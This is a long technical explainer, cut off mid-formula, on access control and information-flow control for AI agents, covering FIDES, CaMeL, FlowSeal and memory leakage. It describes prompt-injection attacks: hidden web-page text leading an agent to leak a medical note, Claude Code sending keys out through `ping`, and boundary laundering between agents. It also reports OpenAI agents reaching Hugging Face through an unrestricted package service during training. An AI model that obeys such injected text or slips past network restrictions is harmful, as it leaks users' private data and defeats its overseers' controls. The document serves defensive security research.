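Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store only the filled ones. An access control list stores a column with its object, so the medical note would have a list of the domains that can access it. A capability list stores a row with its domain, so the personal agent would hold a capability for each object it can access. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants access to it.

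Permissions also change, which makes the matrix hard to reason about. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file. Checking O'Hara's current permissions isn't enough, because O'Hara might be able to change them, or change who is allowed to change them.

The same paper sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or an attack. AirGapAgent's minimizer applies the principle to data.

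Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because the agent's job changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then, its context contains text that other people wrote, which could influence any model that uses the context to work out the new permissions. Clearing the context first is safer but discards the agent's work.

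### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component that enforces the matrix by checking each request against the policy and allowing or blocking it. It has to run on every request, resist tampering, and be simple enough to verify. In an agent, a natural place for it is between the model's tool call and the code that runs the call.

The first requirement is easy to miss in practice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses the incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct network connections, but the restriction didn't cover every route, because the agents could still use a shared service for fetching software packages that made outside requests on their behalf.

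A language model makes a poor reference monitor because nobody can verify it to the standard that role requires. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor blocks 99% of improper requests, an attacker can still exploit it by finding the other 1%. They doubt that anyone can build provable defenses on such a component.

### The confused deputy

Even a reference monitor that follows its policy exactly can allow harm. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the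 compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

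A personal agent can become a confused deputy when hidden text on a hotel's web page tells it to attach the user's medical note to a booking, because the agent can open the note and the hotel can't. Under a capability system, a request from the hotel could refer only to files the hotel had access to. To enforce this, the software would have to know that the request came from the hotel, which is hard once the web page and the user's instructions are in the same context.

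### What access control leaves open

Suppose the user wants the agent to read the medical note to answer a question from the doctor, and also to write to the hotel. Both permissions are appropriate, but the matrix doesn't stop the agent from copying the note into its message to the hotel, because each cell covers one action on one object and no cell covers the two actions together.

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning criticized the access controls of her time because they governed immediate access to data but then relied on programs to be trustworthy. KAIST's lecture slides *Secure Architecture Principles* give two simple ways for a malicious program to abuse this trust. After passing the access check, the program can write the data to a public temporary file or send it to another running program.

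*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack of this kind on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys from another file. The agent then ran `ping`, a command that tests network connections, on an address that contained the keys, and looking up that address sent them to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`. Requiring approval for `ping` closes that route, but an agent that needs the network for its work will probably have others.

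Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" for limiting what people can do with information after they receive it. For example, a tax adviser may see a client's income but may not pass it to a company that compiles mailing lists. Few computer systems could enforce such a limit in 1975.

### Rules for reading and writing

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation in 1973, developed one of the first models to control information flow. They designed it for military data, which has ranks such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. A process (a running program) may not read data ranked above its clearance or write to anything ranked below it.

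The second rule is what access control lacked. Let $\ell(x)$ be the label on $x$, and let $A\sqsubseteq B$ mean that data labeled $A$ may flow to a place labeled $B$. A process $p$ may read $a$ and write to $b$ only if

$$\ell(a)\sqsubseteq\ell(p)\sqsubseteq\ell(b)$$

Any data that passes through the process therefore ends up somewhere with a label at least as strict as its original label. Denning notes that this covers every flow through the process, however the program works internally. That would make the rule suitable for a language model, whose internal workings are hard to inspect.

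The rule would also stop an agent cleared to read the medical note from ever writing to the hotel, even to confirm a date. The user would need one agent to read medical notes and another to contact hotels. AirGapAgent uses a similar division, in which the model that talks to the third party never receives the data that the minimizer withheld.

ADEPT, an early system that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, labeled each new file with the highest classification of any data used to create it. But according to Denning, a process with top secret clearance could still copy top secret data into an existing unclassified file. The shared-work attack on agents also relies on an existing document, the shared page. A label listing the page's readers would block the disclosure even if the agent didn't realize that filling in a blank section would reveal data to them.

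Kenneth Biba reversed these rules in the 1970s to protect integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted. Under his strictest rules, a trusted process may not read untrusted data, and an untrusted process may not write to trusted data. A prompt injection is a failure of integrity because untrusted text has influenced a trusted action, whereas a leaked diagnosis is a failure of confidentiality. The strict rules would stop a trusted agent from reading a hotel's web page. A milder version lets the agent read the page but then treats the agent as untrusted.

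### Denning's lattice

Military classification levels form a single line from low to high, which doesn't suit personal data. A doctor and a hotel are each entitled to information that the other should not have, so neither ranks above the other. Denning generalized these levels to any set of labels that has an order, which shows where data may flow, and a join, which gives the label for anything made from several sources.

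The order has to be consistent. If data may flow from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, it must also be allowed to flow from $A$ to $C$. Otherwise, a program could do in two permitted steps what the policy forbids in one. The join of two labels, written $A\sqcup B$, is the least strict label that both may flow to. If a program computes a value from $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and stores it in $b$, the policy requires

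$$\ell(a_1)\sqcup\dots\sqcup\ell(a_n)\sqsubseteq\ell(b)$$

A set of labels with these properties is a lattice. Denning also requires the set to be finite and to have a lowest label. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents the Bell-LaPadula model as a way to enforce policies of this kind.

A label on personal data can list the people who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels in FIDES, a design for agents. Data may flow only to places whose readers are all on its list. When data from several sources is combined, the join of their labels lists only the readers the sources share.

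Suppose the agent has a medical note that the user and the doctor may read, and an itinerary that the user and the hotel may read. It writes a summary of both. The summary's label is

$$\{\text{user},\text{doctor}\}\sqcup\{\text{user},\text{hotel}\}=\{\text{user},\text{doctor}\}\cap\{\text{user},\text{hotel}\}=\{\text{user}\}$$

The hotel can't receive the summary because it may contain something from the note, and the doctor can't receive it because it may contain something from the itinerary. Only the user may read the summary. Before the agent sends anything, simple code checks the recipients against the label, so a persuasive message from the hotel can't change the result.

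Integrity labels instead list everyone who could have influenced the data, and the join combines the lists. If the doctor wrote the note and the hotel wrote the itinerary, both could have influenced the summary.

Reader labels don't stop a recipient from learning more by combining items it may read. By the definition of the join, if the hotel may read each of two items, it may also read them together. In the earlier firewall example, each detail seemed acceptable to share, but the family's home area, the strawberry allergy, the wheelchair user and the dates when someone was unavailable could together identify the family. A lattice can prevent that identification only by withholding at least one of the details from the hotel.

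### Noninterference and implicit flows

Labels are a way to enforce a policy, but researchers also needed to define when enforcement succeeds. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference, which requires that changing secret data not affect anything an outsider can observe.

To state this formally, divide the data into secret and public. Two states of the system, $d_1$ and $d_2$, are low-equivalent, written $d_1=_L d_2$, if their public parts are the same. A program $P$ that always gives the same result for the same input satisfies noninterference if

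$$d_1=_L d_2\;\Rightarrow\;P(d_1)=_L P(d_2)$$

A program that copies a diagnosis into a booking request fails this test, and this is called an explicit flow. A program also fails if it requests a quiet room for guests who have a diagnosis and a standard room for everyone else. It never sends the diagnosis, but a hotel that knows the rule can tell from the request whether the guest has one. Denning calls this an implicit flow, because the program's choice of action reveals the information.

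Explicit secrecy is a weaker property that rules out only the copying. Take the steps the program actually performed when it started from $d_1$, and let $g$ be their combined effect on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that for every such run,

$$d_1=_L d_2\;\Rightarrow\;g(d_1)=_L g(d_2)$$

For a guest with a diagnosis, the effect of the room program is to set the request to a quiet room. Applying that same effect to the data of a guest without a diagnosis also produces a request for a quiet room, so the public results match and the program passes. The copying program fails because its effect is to set the request to whatever the diagnosis field contains, which produces different requests for the two guests.

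Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy because noninterference would make most agents useless. Noninterference would essentially prohibit an agent from using any tool that writes to a public place after using one that may read secret data. Under explicit secrecy, however, someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the user.

Implicit flows also cause trouble for software that attaches labels while a program runs. Denning illustrates this with a short program by J. S. Fenton. Here `a` is secret and is true if the guest has a diagnosis:

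```
b = false
c = false
if not a: c = true
if not c: b = true
```

At the end, `b` always equals `a`. Suppose the software labels a variable secret only when the program assigns it a value that depends on something secret. If `a` is true, the program skips the first assignment, so `c` stays false and public. The program then sets `b` to true because `c` is false, and `b` stays public because `c` is public. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and secret, but the program skips the last line, so `b` stays false and public. In both cases, `b` is labeled public even though it reveals the value of `a`.

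The information leaks through an assignment that didn't happen, so the software didn't detect it. Denning's solution is to analyze the program before it runs. A compiler can determine that the third line might change `c` depending on `a`, and add an instruction that labels `c` secret whether or not `c` changes.

Blocking a forbidden action can also reveal information. A program could reveal a secret number by attempting a forbidden action that many times, since anyone who read the record of blocked actions could count them. An agent that visibly refuses a hotel's question only when the user has something to hide would leak information in a similar way.

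### Controlled exceptions

A user with a peanut allergy needs the hotel to know something from the medical note, but the labels would forbid sharing it. Declassification is a controlled decision to release data that its label would otherwise restrict. The user might approve the sentence "one guest needs a breakfast without peanuts", and the system would add the hotel as a permitted reader of that sentence but not of the rest of the note. The equivalent for integrity, called endorsement, lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

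An attacker may then target the decision to make an exception. Robust declassification requires that an attacker can't influence whether the system releases data or what it releases. Costa and colleagues achieve a form of this by allowing important tool calls only when nothing untrusted could have influenced them. The system can then treat any release under that rule as intentional.

In information-flow terms, context hijacking is an attack on declassification. AirGapAgent's initial data selection is robust against this attack, but its later requests for user approval are not.

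The decentralized label model, which Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov developed in the late 1990s, covers data that belongs to more than one party. Each owner attaches a separate list of permitted readers. A person may read the data only if every owner's list includes them, and each owner can approve exceptions only to their own list.

Suppose the doctor controls the list on the medical note and the hotel controls the list on the itinerary. The summary carries both lists, so only the user may read it. If the doctor adds the hotel to the note's list, the hotel may read the summary, because it is already on the itinerary's list. But the doctor can't read the summary unless the hotel adds the doctor to the itinerary's list. For a personal agent, this model would be most useful for data that the user shouldn't be able to release alone, such as a friend's private email.

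### Use in practice

TaintDroid, a research version of Android from 2010, is the best-known use of these ideas for personal data on phones. It marked data such as the phone's location when an app read it. It carried the mark, or taint, through the app's variables, files and messages, and reported when marked data was about to leave the phone over the network. It worked on ordinary apps without their developers' help. Like FIDES, TaintDroid tracked explicit flows, so an app could evade it by passing data through implicit ones.

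Information-flow control never became as common as access control. The models were mathematically sound but hard to use. Labels tend to become stricter over time, a problem known as over-tainting or label explosion. In some systems Denning surveyed, a file's label could only rise, even after someone replaced the contents with less sensitive data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that once every piece of data carries every label, tracking it serves no purpose.

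Labeling also takes work. Denning's method for checking a program before it runs requires the programmer to declare a label for every object the program uses. Useful tasks often need exceptions, and someone has to decide on each one, allowing enough for people to get their work done but not so much that the guarantee means little.

### Why a language model is harder to analyze than a program

The most precise of these methods assume that an analyst can determine which inputs affect which outputs. This is often possible for an ordinary program. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), by Dorothy and Peter Denning, describes an automatic check that can prove a program's public results don't depend on its confidential input. The check is simple enough to include in most compilers.

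Programs that a language model writes can also be checked before they run. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) requires an agent to express its actions as a program in Haskell, a programming language that can restrict what a program does through the types of its data. One of the paper's agents compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The function that saves an entry accepts only a special type of data, which the agent can get only by looking up a publication in DBLP. A program that saves an invented entry fails the check and never runs. Zhou and colleagues also used an existing Haskell library for information-flow control without changing it.

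But an agent also has to read text and decide what to write, which happens inside the model, where every earlier word in the context can affect the next one. An analysis of possible dependencies would therefore conclude that each output depends on everything the model has read, which is correct but not very useful. Researchers can't yet trace precisely which parts of the context affected an output, so the safe choice is to give the output the join of all the labels in the context.

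In the hotel booking, an agent that has read both the medical note and the itinerary therefore can't tell the hotel "arriving March 15". The date came from the itinerary, which the hotel may read, but the sentence gets the label $\{\text{user}\}$ because the note was also in the context. FIDES and CaMeL, another design for agents, try to avoid this by keeping restricted or untrusted data away from the model that plans the task.

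## Tracking information flow through a language-model agent

Developers can carry labels through an agent's work without knowing what happens inside the model. The program around the model treats each reply as if it depended on everything in the context and checks the resulting label before any data leaves. Costa and colleagues describe this as a modified agent loop. The basic version is safe but so restrictive that most later designs are meant to let the agent do more while keeping the check.

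### The basic loop

Suppose the agent is confirming a hotel booking. As before, the user and the hotel may read the itinerary, and the user and the doctor may read the medical note. Each item also has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted. The loop then works like this:

1. Each tool attaches labels to the data it returns. For an email, the permitted readers might be its sender and recipients.
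2. The program adds the result to the context. The context's label becomes the join of the labels on everything in it.
3. The model replies, and its reply gets the context's label.
4. If the reply is a tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. The call runs only if it passes.
5. The tool's result gets its own label, and the loop returns to step 2.

For a tool $f$ with arguments $a_i$ that reads the stored data $R(f)$, the label in step 5 is

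$$\ell(\text{result})=\ell(f)\sqcup\bigsqcup_i \ell(a_i)\sqcup\bigsqcup_{x\in R(f)}\ell(x)$$

Here $\ell(f)$ is the label on the choice of tool. The choice needs its own label because untrusted text may have influenced which tool the model picked.

Costa and colleagues give two policies for step 4. The action policy covers calls with real consequences, such as a payment. These may run only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy covers calls that send information. If $S$ is the set of people who may read an argument and $C$ is the set of people who can read the channel, the call may run only if

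$$C\subseteq S$$

The confidentiality policy doesn't stop a prompt injection from influencing the agent, but it restricts the resulting data flows to those the labels permit. The action policy by itself allows the agent to send private data to anyone, as long as nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

### How one email restricts everything after it

Both policies become a problem once the agent reads email. An email from the doctor has the readers {user, doctor}, and an email from the employer has {user, employer}. After the agent has read both, the context's label is {user}, and the agent can no longer write to the doctor, the employer or the hotel, even about something unrelated to those emails. An email from a stranger also makes the context untrusted, so the action policy blocks every payment and booking.

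This is label creep, the over-tainting problem mentioned earlier. Because the context keeps everything the agent has read, whether an action is allowed can depend on the order of the steps. The agent can confirm the booking and then open the mailbox, but if it opens the mailbox first, the confirmation fails.

An agent can also restrict itself by accident. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o asked for a list of Slack channels though the user had already named the channel. The list was untrusted, so reading it made the context untrusted for no benefit. In other tests, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The policy blocked the payment, which the researchers consider correct because anyone who could edit the file could otherwise make payments from the user's bank account.

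### A planner that never reads the data

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, which splits the agent in two. A planner can call tools but reads only trusted text, such as the user's request. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants the agent to summarize meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The planner can arrange this without seeing the notes. An instruction hidden in the notes might spoil the summary, but it can't make the agent call another tool.

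CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a concrete version of this pattern. The planner turns the user's request into a short Python program. For the hotel booking, it might write:

```
email = find_email("flight confirmation")
dates = quarantined_model("Extract the travel dates", email)
send_message(to="hotel", body=dates)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. By the last line, it has recorded that `dates` derives from `email`, so it can check whether the hotel may receive data from that email. If another line read the medical note, the label on `dates` would stay the same, because the dates don't derive from the note. The agent could therefore still tell the hotel when the guest is arriving, a message the basic loop would have blocked.

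CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that every tool call follows a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Outsiders can still influence what happens within the plan. For example, if the plan is to accept a hotel's offer if it includes breakfast and otherwise write to a second hotel, the first hotel's message determines which the agent does. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, because both branches came from the user's request.

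A manipulated quarantined model can also put the wrong content into a permitted message. To prevent this, someone has to write a data policy for CaMeL's interpreter to enforce in addition to the fixed plan. For example, a rule could stop `send_message` from taking anything derived from private data unless the recipient is allowed to read it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL protected agents much better than several lighter defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. One of those defenses repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, and another marks that text so the model can recognize it.

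### When one agent's data becomes another agent's instructions

The guarantee can fail when agents delegate work to each other, even if each one runs CaMeL. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. The coordinator got the applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

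The database agent and the coordinator both kept the instruction away from their planners. But the coordinator then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats every request as trusted. That planner read the attacker's instruction and added an email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They argue that some user request can cause it in almost any group of such agents if at least one has a tool that returns untrusted data.

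The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a message and a set of values. The receiving planner reads only the message, and its program fetches the values at run time. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the coordinator can't put the summary in the message by mistake.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attack runs for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering.

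Two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9%. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defense, although the researchers caution that stronger attacks might succeed. They ran the tests without any data policies, so the results are evidence that attackers could not change the agents' plans, but they don't show whether private data could leave in a message the plan allowed. Multi-CaMeL also suits a group of agents under one developer's control, because an outside agent, such as a travel company's, has no obligation to preserve the user's labels.

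CaMeL's planner has to write its program before any results are available, which is awkward when the next step depends on them. In the Haskell design by Zhou and colleagues, a program can call the agent again and include the results so far in the new prompt. The new call may read untrusted text and be misled by it, but the program it writes has to pass the same type check as the first one, or a stricter one, so it can't take any action that the original policy ruled out.

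### Hiding only what would raise the label

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model sees results and decides what to do next. When a tool returns data, code checks each part. If a part would make the context's label stricter, the code stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0.subject`. Everything else stays visible, so the model might see when an email arrived but not its subject or body.

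The model can use the variable's name in a later tool call, and code then inserts the real value. This is similar to the placeholders described earlier, except that the value keeps its original label, which the policy can check. The parts of one call can also have different labels. For example, a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text from a web search in the body.

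Some tasks require the planner to know something about the hidden data. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can do this as follows:

1. The agent reads the emails, and their contents go into a variable.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The software only lets the quarantined model answer yes or no.
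3. The planner looks at the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the meeting details in a fixed format. These stay in a variable.
5. The planner creates the calendar event from that variable without reading the details.

After step 3, the planner has seen something that depends on untrusted emails, so a strict action policy would block the calendar event. FIDES therefore adds a data type to each label. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

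$$\text{yes/no}\sqsubseteq\text{choice from a list}\sqsubseteq\text{free text}$$

A policy can then allow the agent to create an event based on an untrusted yes or no, while still rejecting untrusted free text, because an attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it.

This works better for integrity than for privacy, because a prompt injection needs room for an instruction, while a secret can be as small as one bit, such as the answer to "Does the guest have a psychiatric diagnosis?" The labels also don't record how many answers have accumulated, because the join of two yes/no labels is still a yes/no label. Twenty such answers can identify one possibility among $2^{20}$, or about a million. A policy that checked the whole history could limit the number of answers. Costa and colleagues say the loop would be easy to extend this way, but the policies in their paper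 check only the latest action.

### What FIDES achieved and what it guarantees

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and manually removed attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful. An ordinary agent allowed 152 attacks. FIDES allowed none with its policy checks on and 21 with them off, about the same as the 20 allowed by a defense that removes unnecessary tools at the start of the task.

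The ordinary agent also allowed none once it had the same checks, so the protection comes from the checks. The variables are meant to let the agent finish more of its work with those checks in place.

The test favored FIDES in one respect. The researchers labeled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labeled as trusted. A real system has to assign labels without knowing where attacks will come from. It may also record the wrong set of readers for an email, because the addresses don't show who else has received a forwarded copy.

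Two features that matter for privacy also got little or no testing. FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, not confidential data, and the tested version didn't restrict answers to a fixed type.

The formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, so the agent's choice of actions can still reveal something about secret data. The guarantee also does not cover what an observer could learn from the timing or size of messages. It depends on correct labels, and the proof assumes the model always gives the same reply to the same input.

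### Working out what really influenced a reply

Label creep would matter less if software could work out which parts of the context affected a reply. Costa and colleagues describe one such method, permissive label propagation, which Siddiqui and colleagues developed in 2024. It looks for a smaller set of messages that would lead to a similar response, then has the model rewrite the response from that set alone. The new response gets only those messages' labels.

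For the hotel, the method might drop the medical note and regenerate "arriving March 15" from the itinerary. This is fairly safe because the model writes the new response without the dropped message and so can't copy from it. If the method wrongly drops something important, the response gets worse. A system that kept the original response and gave it a looser label would leak data whenever its estimate was wrong. Some risk remains with regeneration, because the choice of what to drop could depend on the secret.

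*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reads the log of a finished task to check whether data from an untrusted source affected a sensitive action. It first looks for exact copies of the data, partial copies and text with a similar meaning. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the log had contained something neutral in place of the suspect data. This can reveal an attack that changed which tool the agent used without leaving any of the attacker's words in the tool call.

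Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 cases, half of which contained a real flow from source to action. NeuroTaint's F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. These scores are weak evidence of how well FIDES protects data, because they treat it as a detector and penalize it for flagging paths that untrusted data could have taken but didn't. A system that blocks actions in advance has to flag such paths. NeuroTaint can help a developer find out what went wrong, but it analyzes the log only after the hotel has received the diagnosis.

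Most of this work is recent. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, lists CaMeL as peer-reviewed but FIDES and NeuroTaint as not yet reviewed. It advises more caution about conclusions in this area.

### When a third party simply asks

CaMeL's fixed plan and FIDES's action policy defend against prompt injection by keeping an outsider's text from deciding what the agent does. But a third party who asks for data in conversation may not need to change the agent's actions to get it, because the user has already told the agent to answer.

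Suppose the user says, "Answer the hotel's questions about my stay." A CaMeL planner might write:

```
question = read_message(sender="hotel")
answer = quarantined_model("Answer from the profile", question, profile)
send_message(to="hotel", body=answer)
```

The hotel asks which medical conditions its staff should know about. The program runs exactly as the planner wrote it, and the quarantined model includes the diagnosis in its answer. The agent follows the user's plan, uses the right tool and writes to the right recipient, so control-flow integrity holds.

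FIDES's action policy can't separate good answers from bad ones here either. Its strict form requires every argument to be trusted. Any answer to the hotel depends on the hotel's untrusted question, so the agent couldn't answer at all. The looser form requires only the recipient to be trusted, which lets the agent answer about breakfast but also lets it disclose the diagnosis.

The confidentiality policy, or an equivalent data policy in CaMeL, can stop the disclosure. If the hotel isn't permitted to read the diagnosis, code blocks the message however reasonable the question sounds. This works only if someone has labeled the data correctly and in enough detail. For example, if the profile is a single record that only the user and the doctor may read, the hotel can't receive the peanut allergy, and adding the hotel as a reader would let it receive the diagnosis too.

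Shim and colleagues make a similar criticism of three other information-flow designs for language models, f-Secure, ACE and PFI. These designs' policies protect the agent's plan, so they don't cover questions that obtain private data without changing the plan. The usual tests don't reveal this gap. AgentDojo's attacks are instructions planted in the data that tools return, and an agent that blocks all of them might still answer every improper question from a hotel.

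### FlowSeal

FlowSeal, the defense that Shim and colleagues published in September 2026, is designed for third parties who ask. It works at the point where the agent calls a tool:

1. Before the agent starts, the user or an automated process registers the sensitive records. Each gets a label with its owner and the people who may receive it. The labels come from sources such as email senders, document permissions and contact lists, so the agent doesn't have to decide what is sensitive.
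2. When the agent reads something, code scans the result for registered records and keeps track of them. A summary of two records inherits the restrictions on both.
3. When the agent tries to write or share anything, code called the interceptor stops the call and looks at the destination. It allows calls to recipients the owner trusts and blocks calls to those on a blacklist. For anyone else, it finds the records that the recipient has no permission to receive.
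4. A separate language model gets those records and the text the agent wants to send. It answers "safe" or "blocked". It doesn't see the conversation or any explanation of why the disclosure is needed.
5. If the answer is "blocked", the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for permission.

The agent also has tools for listing the protected records and requesting consent, but the protection works even if it never uses them. In the shared-work attack, the agent that holds a man's diagnosis fails to identify filling in his former wife's page as a disclosure. Under FlowSeal, the agent still has to call a tool to edit the page, and that call triggers the check. In Shim and colleagues' example, the interceptor blocks the clinical notes, and the agent replaces them with a general sentence about standard wellness support.

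FlowSeal also deals with label creep differently from FIDES. When the agent tells a hotel "arriving March 15", the checker compares that sentence with the medical note and should find no connection, so the message can go out even though the agent has read the note. The checker evaluates only what the sentence would reveal, so the software doesn't need to track what influenced the model.

Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with the SPR identity check on the same scenarios. With FlowSeal, the share of sensitive items that leaked fell from 52.2% to 0.5% under the shared-work attack and from 75.6% to 2.3% under the deletion attack. Under the split-channel attack, it fell to 2.2% from either 43.8% or 38.5% (the paper's table and text give different starting figures). FlowSeal's highest leak rate in these tests was 3.3%, under attacks adapted from ConVerse. These are large improvements against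 attacks that defeated every prompt-based defense in the study, though the same team designed the attacks and the defense.

### How much the theorem covers

Shim and colleagues also prove that, under FlowSeal, the agent can't send anything derived from a protected record to an unauthorized recipient unless the checker wrongly returns "safe".

That exception covers nearly all the difficult cases. FlowSeal treats every registered record as if the agent had read it from the start, so the labels alone would block almost any message to an unfamiliar recipient. The checker decides which of these messages may go out. The theorem therefore guarantees that the check always happens, unlike the SPR identity check, which the agent could fail to start. Only tests can show how often the checker is right.

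The checker's main weakness is paraphrase. It sometimes misses a sensitive detail that the agent has reworded or placed inside a longer sentence, and it sometimes blocks a harmless message that mentions a protected record. It also can't protect a record that nobody registered, and FlowSeal released a health detail in one ConVerse conversation for this reason. Shim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could also split a fact across several messages that each look harmless.

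Shim and colleagues also ran FlowSeal in the live Gmail and Notion test where the deletion attack had defeated PrivacyChecker, and found no leaks. The test counted a leak only when a sensitive fact appeared word for word in something the agent wrote to Notion. In their example, the agent had drafted a list of "verified entries" that included the diagnoses, which is much easier to catch than the silent deletion of false entries. The live result is therefore weak evidence that FlowSeal stops leaks through deletion alone.

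In FIDES's published algorithm, code checks the policy before each tool call and stops the call if the check fails. In their comparison, Shim and colleagues mistakenly write that the language model performs all of the policy enforcement, which would leave FIDES open to their attacks. They did not run FIDES, partly because they could not connect it to their benchmark. Nobody has tested FIDES against the shared-work attack, but with accurate labels its confidentiality policy should block it, because the former wife can read the page but isn't a permitted reader of the diagnosis.

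Prompt injection is outside FlowSeal's threat model. Shim and colleagues accept that an injected instruction might make the agent release data without triggering the defense, and they suggest using other tools against prompt injection. Even when the interceptor runs, the checker has to read the agent's draft. An attacker who can influence that draft might get the agent to include a sentence meant for the checker, such as a claim that the owner has already approved the text. This would let the attacker reach the checker even though the checker never sees the conversation. The paper reports no test of such an attack.

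## Persistent memory and leakage from one context to another

FIDES, CaMeL and FlowSeal control where data goes while an agent works on a task. Many assistants also keep facts about the user between conversations, so a diagnosis the user mentions in March can appear in a hotel booking in June. By then, the assistant has usually lost the context in which the user mentioned it.

### How assistant memory works

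Companies publish few details of their memory systems, but a typical one works like this:

1. During or after a conversation, a language model picks out facts that seem worth keeping and writes each one as a short statement, such as "User has panic disorder".
2. Software saves the statements, often alongside the old conversations.
3. When the user makes a new request, the software looks for memories with a related meaning.
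4. It puts those memories into the model's context with the developer's instructions and the request.

For step 3, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. With $e(m)$ as the embedding of a memory and $e(q)$ as that of the request, the software retrieves the memory if

$$\frac{e(m)\cdot e(q)}{\lVert e(m)\rVert\,\lVert e(q)\rVert}\geq\tau$$

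where $\tau$ is a threshold the developer sets. Some assistants skip this step. As Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues explain in *CIMemories* (2025), models can now read so much text at once that developers often just put the memories in front of every conversation.

Suppose a user tells the agent about their panic disorder while preparing for a doctor's appointment, and months later asks it to find a hotel where they can sleep well. Because sleep and panic disorder are related, a similarity search may retrieve the diagnosis. The stored statement still records whom the information is about and what type it is, but not that the user meant it for a doctor or that it was for medical care. A fact's similarity to the request is a poor guide to whether the hotel should have it.

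The text around the memories can add to the problem. The ChatGPT template that Mireshghallah and colleagues used includes an instruction that the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed".

### Measuring leaks from memory

CIMemories tests whether a model with a large memory shares the right parts of it. It has 10 invented users with an average of 147 facts each. For each user, a language model took a short biography, three life events (such as a promotion or a spouse's affair) and nine areas of life, and wrote up to seven facts for each combination of event and area. Each user has about 46 tasks, which involve writing a message to a particular recipient, such as a loan application to a bank officer.

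GPT-5 labeled which facts each task needed and which would be inappropriate to share. It answered ten times in each of three roles taken from privacy surveys: a person who distrusts organizations with their data, one who weighs costs against benefits, and one who is mostly unconcerned. The researchers scored only the facts on which all the answers agreed. An average task had about 7 necessary facts, 84 inappropriate ones, and 56 that were not scored.

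The model under test received all of the user's memories and wrote the message. DeepSeek-R1 then judged which facts the message revealed. A fact counted only if its full value appeared explicitly, so the scores don't count hints and partial disclosures.

Let $A$ be the set of facts that at least one task should withhold, $T_a$ the tasks that should withhold fact $a$, and $y_{t,i}$ the model's $i$-th message for task $t$. With $R(y,a)=1$ if message $y$ reveals $a$ and 0 otherwise, the violation score is

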